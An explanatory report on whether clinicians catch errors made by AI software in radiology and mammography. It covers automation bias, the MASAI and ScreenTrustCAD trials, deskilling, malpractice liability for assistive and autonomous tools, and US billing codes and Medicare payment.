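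The share of wrong drafts that radiologists correct is a better measure than the rate of agreement. Suppose two departments each receive 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain an important error. If radiologists correct 40 of the wrong drafts in one department and five in the other, 10 wrong reports reach patients from the first and 45 from the second. Yet both departments would have signed all 1,000 reports and left at least 95% of the drafts unchanged. A hospital could measure the difference by planting known errors in test drafts, as the 2024 pilot did, and counting how many remain when the radiologist is ready to sign.

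## Does a clinician's review catch the software's errors?

Radiologists and software both miss disease, but not always in the same patients, so a radiologist who uses the software should miss less than either would alone. This is the main safety argument for assistive tools. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 joint statement by five radiology societies, presents the argument but notes that recent studies call it into question.

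### The argument in numbers

Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram and 100 of them have cancer. A radiologist working alone finds 80 of the cancers and recalls 300 healthy women. The software marks 85 of the cancers and 990 healthy women. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the software is just as likely to mark a cancer the radiologist misses as one the radiologist finds.

| How the radiologist uses the software | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
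|---|---|---|
| Does not use it | 20 | 300 |
| Accepts every mark | 3 | 1,260 |
| Accepts half the marks on areas they had passed over | 11.5 | 780 |
| Also drops half of their own findings that have no mark | 17.5 | 645 |
| Leaves the decision to the software | 15 | 990 |

If the radiologist accepts every mark, the pair misses 3 cancers, because the software marks 17 of the 20 that the radiologist overlooks. The pair also recalls 960 more healthy women, or about 56 for each additional cancer found. If the radiologist accepts only half the marks, the pair finds 8.5 of the 17 and misses 11.5 of the 20.

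Radiologists can also miss cancers by dismissing their own findings when the software doesn't mark them. The software fails to mark 12 of the 80 cancers that the radiologist finds unaided. If the radiologist dismisses half of those 12, that loses 6 cancers, and the pair misses 17.5 in total, slightly fewer than the radiologist alone but more than the software alone.

This radiologist follows the software in half of all disagreements, whether or not it is right, so the number of missed cancers is the average of the radiologist's 20 and the software's 15. The review adds something only if the radiologist can tell correct marks from false ones. A radiologist who accepted half the correct marks but only one in twenty of the false ones would still find the 8.5 extra cancers, and would recall 48 more healthy women instead of 480. To miss fewer cancers than the software alone, the same radiologist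 could dismiss no more than 3 of the 12 cancers that the radiologist had found and the software had left unmarked. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) works out general conditions for such a gain and compares them with seven clinical studies in which experts gave an opinion before and after seeing the software's.

The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Part of the gap exists because some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening, but part is probably because the same cancers are hard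 for both radiologists and software to detect. If the software marked only 9 of the 20 cancers that the radiologist overlooks, and the radiologist accepted all 9 marks, the pair would still miss 11.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Experiments can measure how often radiologists correct the software. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious a mammogram looks and what should happen next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

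| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the software's suggestion was wrong. However, the correct and wrong suggestions were given on different mammograms, so the ones with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. A fairer comparison has the same people read the same images with and without the software.

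Researchers at the University of Nottingham made that comparison in 2026, in the experiment where false "normal" results cut readers' median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Cameras tracked the eyes of ten readers as they interpreted 60 mammograms without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial product. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the software (0.44 times per second against 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds against 0.56), AuntMinnie reports. Automation bias would be expected to produce differences in this direction, but these look too small to explain the loss of almost half the sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless because the software had not marked them.

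The same readers coped better with false marks. On the 14 normal mammograms that the software wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the software. On one of these, six of the ten readers suspected cancer unaided, but only two did when the software showed three marks with scores of 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured them. Practice may also have helped, since everyone read without the software first. The researchers chose the cases to include many software errors, so the results show what happens after an error but not how often errors harm patients.

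False marks can still mislead readers, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans with and without the software's marks. When the software had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of ratings, down from 63.3% without the marks. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

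As with draft reports, a false mark is easier to reject than a missing one is to notice.

### Discounting good advice

Radiologists can also give the software too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions, with or without the software's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The software gave a probability for each disease. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, the study's reference standard.

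The software, an academic program called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the software's shrank by 18.3%. Yet on average their accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the software did not have, did make them more accurate.

The average hid effects in opposite directions. Predictions helped when the software was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine two pieces of evidence:

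log(final odds) = b × (software's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who weighed both pieces of evidence correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The best estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the software's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

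Giving the software's prediction too little weight would only make the software less useful, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The harm came from radiologists also treating the prediction as new evidence when it was based partly on features they had already seen.

For example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance of disease, while the software estimates 30%. For a patient about whom nothing else is known, 30% might be well above the usual risk and so count as evidence of disease. But the software has analysed the same shadow, and 30% may be low for patients with such a shadow. In that case, the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who forgets that both estimates rest on the same shadow will raise it. According to the model, ignoring this overlap would move the radiologist's estimate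 in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

The finding of neglect does not necessarily contradict the mammography experiments, because the tasks were different. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a single recommended category, which they could adopt, while those in Agarwal's saw a probability that they had to combine with their own estimate. People can also give a prediction too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. Agarwal's results are limited because the software, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and the radiologists learned about it from instructions and 50 examples rather than months of use.

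Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined which radiologists benefited from the software. They analysed how 140 radiologists from the same experiment assessed 15 kinds of finding, so their study is not an independent replication. Without the software, the radiologists' average error ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. With it, error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist it helped most and rose by 1.3 points for the one it harmed most. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

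Radiologists' skill did not predict how much they gained from the software either. An apparent link between the two disappeared when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When both are measured on the same cases, readers who do badly often seem to gain most, but part of a bad result is bad luck, so they would probably do better the second time with or without help. The software's accuracy did matter, since inaccurate predictions made the radiologists' own estimates worse.

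This makes it hard for a hospital to decide in advance who should use the software. Seniority may protect against an obviously false mark, as in the aneurysm experiment, but it's a poor predictor of whether a radiologist will be more accurate overall with the software. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from it, and a department could at least test how well its radiologists judge their accuracy.

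### What happens after months of use

An experiment that lasts a few sessions can't show how trust develops. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. When the software reported no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

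The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully, and either would produce the same figures. Distinguishing the two would require knowing which flagged patients really had a clot, and whether the radiologists' rejections had become more accurate as well as rarer. Patient mortality did not change, which is evidence against large harm, but mortality is too coarse a measure to reveal a modest rise in missed clots. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which increased the pressure to accept the software's answer.

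Individual radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting almost all of them. Two patients with identical scans could therefore receive different amounts of checking, even at the same hospital with the same software.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence in favour of assisted reading comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial at four Swedish sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women either to reading with software or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the software group worked:

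1. The program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
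4. The program labelled about the top 1% as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist read every examination, so the software was assistive throughout. The only thing it determined on its own was whether a woman got a second reader. The number of readings fell sharply because only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, the score that led to a second reading.

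| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The figures for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity come from the trial's full results, published after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. It succeeded, because the ratio between the groups was 0.88 and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below 1.20. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not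 show that the software prevents interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity came mostly from additional cancers found at screening. The software group had 76 more of these than the group without it, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 versus 93, calculated from the rates). Random assignment should have put nearly equal numbers of women with cancer in each group, so without the software, most of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never. Earlier diagnosis could help women whose cancers would have been found later, but it would only harm those whose cancers would never have been found.

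The types of cancer found are encouraging on this point. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The software group did not have more low-grade DCIS, the kind least likely to become dangerous. Still, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

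MASAI shows that one experienced radiologist with this software, plus a second for high-risk cases, can do at least as well as two without it. The experiments with wrong suggestions pointed to a worse result, but they are compatible with MASAI because their test sets were full of the software's mistakes, while missed cancers are rare in screening. If the software helps with many cancers and misleads with a few, overall results can improve even though radiologists catch few of its errors.

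The trial also compared whole workflows, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks, the scores or the second reader on high-risk cases. Hernström and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the scores, hoping that low scores would reduce false alarms and high scores would reduce missed cancers. They called this a "beneficial bias". It helps when the scores are right, but it could lead the single reader to look less carefully when a cancer has a low score.

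Despite their instructions, the radiologists often overruled the software's alarms, recalling only 38.9% of the women it labelled extra-high risk. The false-alarm rate could not have stayed so low without that selection. This is good evidence that people filter out false alarms, but the trial provides no comparable count of how often they found cancers that the software had rated low risk.

The Swedish results may not apply everywhere. The mammograms all came from one make of machine and were read by sixteen radiologists, most of whom read more than 5,000 examinations a year. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-STREAM, a large prospective study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, found 13.8% more cancers with software and no significant change in recalls. So the benefit is not confined to Sweden, though its size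 varies with the software and how clinics use it.

### Does the clinician keep the skill to check?

A clinician who relies on software for years may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel on live video and the software highlights possible growths. A standard measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer.

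*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without software in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so its size is uncertain. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance was part of the explanation.

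The study had no comparison group of centres that did not adopt the software, so other changes at the same time, such as in workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed to the finding. Sánchez therefore treats it as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Three months is also a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the software's highlights, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

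Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of software-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal. In principle, software that keeps pointing out small growths could teach doctors to see them.

Even if the Polish figure is right, patients may gain overall. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, software raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 29.1%, or about 9 percentage points. If doctors gain 9 points when the software is on and lose 6 when it is off, the average improves as long as they use it in more than 40% of examinations. This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines two unrelated studies. It also leaves out patients who come on a day when the software is down.

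For assistive tools, the greater concern is the quality of the clinician's check. In the earlier example, suppose the radiologist's own detection falls from 80 cancers to 75 after years of using the software. If the radiologist still follows the software in half of all disagreements, the pair misses 20 cancers, as many as the radiologist used to miss unaided. A comparison with the radiologist working unaided today, who misses 25, would still show five fewer misses with the software.

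Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. In an editorial on the Nottingham experiment, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for particular care in preparing residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

### Software alone against the pair

In Agarwal's experiment, the software sometimes did better without radiologists. When it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, its prediction was more accurate than the estimate of a radiologist who had seen that prediction, but radiologists were more accurate when the software's prediction was uncertain. Sánchez describes a similar result outside imaging, from a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

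*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a mammography program that raised readers' AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89 when they used it. In other test sets, the same program outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists by itself. The recommendations also cite a review in which software was more accurate than radiologists in reader studies but only about as accurate in screening programmes. Radiologists may read less accurately in an experiment than they do with real patients, which would make the software look better by comparison.

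In one American study, software alone was clearly worse than radiologists at reading digital mammograms. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports that the radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6% and recalled 7.2% of women. When only "elevated risk" counted as positive, the software had a sensitivity of 74.4% and would have recalled 14.0%. Counting intermediate risk as well raised its sensitivity to 94.0%, but it would then have recalled 41.8% of women.

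The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms, offers the best case for using software alone. Compared with two radiologists, software alone found 0.98 times as many cancers (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist plus software found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09), so the human reader added only a little. However, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that even with "software alone", examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. The software acted without a radiologist only when it cleared an examination.

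Software can be very good at recognising clearly normal examinations but poor at deciding which women to recall. Radiologists in MASAI recalled well under half of the women whom the software rated most likely to have cancer. The evidence that software can replace a reader is therefore much stronger for clearing normal images than for acting on suspicious ones, and Vara's European certificate likewise allows it to replace a reader only for normal images.

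To justify autonomy even there, the software working alone must be compared with a clinician who uses it, because that is what patients would otherwise get. Beating the average radiologist is not enough. The comparison must be made at similar false-alarm rates and with patients and equipment like the clinic's own. The software must also identify in advance which cases it handles better, since a good average does not justify autonomy if the errors are scattered among cases that look certain. PRAIM's calculation for "normal" mammograms meets part of this test, but no randomised trial has yet compared the two arrangements with some women's mammograms actually left unread by a clinician.

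Agarwal's analysis also considered only one disease at a time. Software may rule out pneumonia on a chest X-ray with high confidence but give an uncertain result for the heart. A radiologist who has to open the image to check the heart can also check for pneumonia with little extra effort.

### Making the check work better

The simplest remedy is for radiologists to read the images before they look at the software's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls this the easiest protection against adopting someone else's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* adds that radiologists could write down their first impression. An image viewer could enforce this order by hiding the software's marks until the radiologist records an opinion.

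In the example with 100 cancers, if reading first stopped radiologists from dropping unmarked findings, the pair would miss 11.5 cancers instead of 17.5. The department could also use the recorded opinions to see how often radiologists change a right answer to a wrong one. But reading first takes time, and users of the early mammography software did not always follow the rule. Reading first also does little to reduce neglect. Some of Agarwal's radiologists read all their X-rays unaided before they saw any predictions, and the estimates of how badly they combined the evidence are based partly on those sessions.

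Hiding low-value marks saves readers' attention. In the Nottingham experiment, the product marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none. A higher display threshold would remove many false marks but leave more cancers unmarked, and readers did worst on unmarked cancers. The researchers recommended reducing missed cancers without adding marks, which manufacturers can do only by improving the software, not by moving the threshold.

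Another possibility is to hide the software's uncertain predictions, which did the harm in Agarwal's experiment. But radiologists would soon learn what a missing prediction meant and might treat it as a warning or as a reassurance, and finding out which would require a test.

According to RSNA, Thomas Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each result, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities and had to pass a comprehension test before they started. Some could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not significantly change the software's effect. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians who had received training in AI.

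A more promising approach is to reduce the number of decisions in which a person has to combine the software's opinion with their own. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide X-rays among the software, a radiologist working alone and a radiologist using the software, for one common finding and assuming that a reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the software should decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the software's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist using the software.

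ScreenTrustCAD instead hid the software's results from the radiologists while they read, so the software could not influence their search. A consensus conference then discussed the examinations that either a radiologist or the software had flagged. In the numerical example, the radiologist and the software would disagree about 29 of the cancers and 1,230 healthy women. If the conference judged four-fifths of the disputed cancers correctly, the programme would miss about 9 cancers in total, fewer than with any of the realistic habits in the table. But the conference would have to discuss about one examination in eight, far too many for most programmes, so the software would need a higher threshold and would detect fewer cancers.

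Dividing the cases also changes how often radiologists see cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rare. If 0.4% of screened women have cancer and software removes half of the examinations, all of them normal, the rate in the rest doubles to 0.8%. That might make radiologists a little more alert, though Wolfe wondered whether they would behave as if the rate were higher still. A radiologist who reads only the examinations that software has rated low, as a single reader did for most women in MASAI, might be less alert, because cancers are rarest there and the low score is another reason not to expect one.

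## Who is responsible once a tool is in use?

Clinicians who review the software's output catch only some of its errors, so some patients will be harmed by mistakes that nobody noticed. In a hypothetical case, a medical assistant photographs the retinas of a woman with diabetes. The photographs show retinopathy, but the software misses it, and the clinic tells her that her eyes are fine. Fourteen months later she bleeds into one eye, loses most of its sight and decides to sue.

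Who the patient can blame depends on who looked at the photographs. In the assistive version of the case, an ophthalmologist read them with the software's marks on the screen and also saw no disease. In the autonomous version, the software's negative result went straight to her family doctor, who passed it on.

### Malpractice and product liability

A malpractice claim concerns a clinician's conduct. The patient has to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and injured her as a result. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, explain that courts typically ask whether the physician followed medical custom or acted reasonably given the medical knowledge of the time. A hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example if it never trained the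 staff who operate the camera.

In a product liability claim, the patient argues that the software's design was unsafe, that her clinic's copy was faulty or that the warnings were inadequate. She may also accuse the manufacturer of negligence, for instance because it tested the software on the same images it had used for training. The clinic may have a separate claim for breach of contract if the software performs worse than the manufacturer promised.

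The missed diagnosis alone proves none of this. IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients with the disease in its main trial, and the FDA accepted that rate, so a single miss is consistent with software that works as described. The woman would need more evidence, such as a miss rate at her clinic far above the published one. She would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have saved her sight.

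| Possible defendant | An ophthalmologist read the photographs | The software reported alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The ophthalmologist, if a careful colleague would have seen the disease | The family doctor, for ignoring symptoms or testing an unsuitable patient |
| Clinic or hospital | For its employees' negligence or poor training | The same, and for using a camera the label doesn't allow |
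| Manufacturer | Possibly, but it will argue that the ophthalmologist made the decision | The most obvious defendant, since nobody else interpreted the photographs |

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when a tool is assistive. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* takes the same view of American radiology, and expects vendors to carry more of the risk if autonomous products arrive. Radiologists are less sure. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

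Assistive software could also raise the standard courts apply. If most ophthalmologists come to use a reliable program, a colleague who reads images without it and misses a case may look careless.

Legal scholars have identified eight situations a physician using such software might face and, according to Saenz and colleagues, expected liability in only two: when the physician disregards a correct recommendation for standard care, and when the physician follows an incorrect recommendation for non-standard care. Simulated jurors, however, often excused the physician in the second situation. From this, Saenz and colleagues conclude that following rigorously validated software should reduce a physician's risk of liability. Michael Abràmoff, a co-author, founded IDx-DR's manufacturer, which benefits if physicians believe this.

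The scheme fits treatment advice better than image reading. When software wrongly reports that a retina is healthy, the ophthalmologist has no unusual treatment to question. A court would more likely ask whether a careful reader would have seen the disease.

### Who accepts liability for autonomous tools?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US physicians, has had a policy on liability for these systems since 2019, which appears in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). The AMA considers developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, and says they "must accept this liability". It also says they should carry insurance and put the commitment into their agreements with users. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a system and this prevents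 them from reducing the risk, the AMA wants the hospital or insurer to bear the liability.

The AMA argues that liability should fall on whoever knows the risks best and can do most to prevent harm. In the autonomous version of the case, the family doctor cannot read a retinal photograph and had no part in setting the software's threshold, so making the doctor pay would do little to prevent the next miss. But the AMA represents the doctors who would otherwise pay, and its policy doesn't bind courts.

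Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, states in its *Company Overview* that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". Abràmoff told the American Medical Association that primary care doctors who use the system outsource the decision to it and should not be held responsible for its performance. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, goes further by making the creator's liability part of the definition of autonomous AI. By that definition, software that reports without a clinician would not count as autonomous if its maker disclaimed liability, even though patients would face the same risk of a missed diagnosis.

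The company's promise covers the algorithm's performance, so the company could still blame the clinic for a missed diagnosis if the assistant used the wrong camera or the doctor tested someone who already had blurred vision. Saenz and colleagues note that developers may also negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover harm that its own staff cause. No such terms appear in the overview. A contract between the company and the clinic would not stop the patient from suing her doctor, though it could determine who pays in the end.

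Hanhart and colleagues describe the arrangement as exceptional. Most AI vendors disclaim liability, which leaves it with clinicians who have limited control over the software. Critics call clinicians in this position "liability sinks".

Although the AMA supports developer liability, its policies call for a "qualified human" to be able to override the software, with few exceptions. The AMA defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, which the family doctor in the example could not. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA resolved that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists conditions for tools that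 do act autonomously. Such tools must work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction, and have auditable safety data. A clinic could probably use IDx-DR in this way, because a physician can order the examination without reading the photographs.

State law may be stricter than federal regulation. In early 2025, California's attorney general said in a bulletin that AI tools may not replace a physician's decision-making. BioWorld observed that this would seem to make some FDA-cleared products illegal there.

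### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Courts have decided little about who is responsible once a tool is in use. Saenz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that clarity would come only once judges had ruled on lawsuits. In November 2024, the American Medical Association still described the question as novel in *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* and expected the courts to settle most of it. Precedents will accumulate slowly, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and leave no public record, and the rest can take years.

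Diagnostic errors can expose radiologists to costly malpractice claims. In an analysis of nearly 400,000 cases, 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases since 2010 averaged $344,197, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

With so few rulings, researchers have turned to experiments. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after the delay. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities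 for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors judged it more harshly when the software had been right. Agreement with the software offered little protection by itself (50% versus 56%). Agreement helped more when jurors knew the false omission rate, the share of the software's negative results that are wrong (100% minus the NPV). Bernstein attributes this to people assuming that AI is perfect until they see that it makes errors. Alternatively, a low error rate may have made it seem reasonable to trust a negative result.

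In a second experiment, the same research group varied when the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had rejected. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's alert. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the alert, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

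Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect the radiologist in court as well as guard against automation bias. In this scenario, however, the second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. AJMC (2026) reports that the researchers also don't know whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

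People reading a short summary only roughly approximate a jury that hears weeks of evidence and deliberates. The US results also may not apply to other legal systems. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, examined the question for systems in which court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability.

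If real juries behave like the mock ones, a radiologist has a reason to accept an alert that is probably false. Accepting it means another scan for the patient, but rejecting it could lead to a lawsuit against the radiologist. Some hospitals store the software's findings permanently with the images, so the patient's lawyer could show the jury the mark that the radiologist dismissed. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, warns that patients then suffer the anxiety of unnecessary tests and everyone bears the cost. Accepting such alerts would also weaken the filtering of false alarms that kept recalls low in the MASAI trial.

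Neither experiment tested jurors' views of a clinic that relied on autonomous software. Medical Economics (2025) reports that some malpractice insurers have added terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting coverage to uses the FDA has approved.

### Three classes of billing code

American clinics bill for their work with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the AMA maintains. An appendix to the code set sorts software into three classes, and an AMA panel revised the definitions in May 2026. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* sets them out:

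- Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or category. A physician or other qualified professional must interpret the results and write the report.
- Augmentative software derives a measure of that kind, which must contribute to the patient's care, but it draws no independent conclusion.
- Autonomous software derives such measures and independently produces an interpretation.

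These classes depend mainly on the software's output, so they do not match the division between images a clinician reads and images nobody reads. A radiologist reads the images with both CADe and QuantX, but a CADe mark on a mammogram would probably count as assistive, while QuantX would seem to be augmentative because it produces an index.

The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or a next step, and a professional decides whether to act on it. At Level II, the professional has a reasonable chance to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless someone intervenes. For a patient with retinopathy, Level I software might recommend a referral, Level II software might book one unless the doctor cancels it within a day, and Level III software might book it at once. IDx-DR seems closest to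 Level I. The doctor controls the referral but may not have checked the photographs.

The panel had accepted 43 codes classified this way by mid-2026, compared with one in 2021, according to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Most AI services get temporary codes, which let researchers collect data on the services' use and results before the panel considers permanent codes.

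### What Medicare pays for

Autonomous eye screening has its own permanent billing code, 92229, for retinal imaging with automated analysis and a diagnostic report at the point of care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) struggled to price it because the agency normally adds up the cost of staff time and equipment, and much of the cost here was software. According to Bruce Document Blog (2026), CMS left the price to its regional contractors in 2021. For 2022 it set a national rate of about $45 to $46, using the value of another eye-care code.

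Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026) lists the current national rates, which cover both eyes:

| Code | Who or what interprets the photographs | Medicare payment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Staff, remotely | $18.70 |
| 92228 | A physician, remotely | $30.39 |
| 92229 | Software | $46.76 |

The 2027 rate will probably be slightly lower. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the conversion factor, the dollar amount Medicare multiplies by each service's relative value, will fall from about $33.40 to $32.63 for most physicians. If the relative value stayed the same, code 92229 would pay about $45.70. But *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule Rule* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) notes that the July proposals for 2027 also included changes to how CMS calculates practice expenses, which make up most of this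 code's value.

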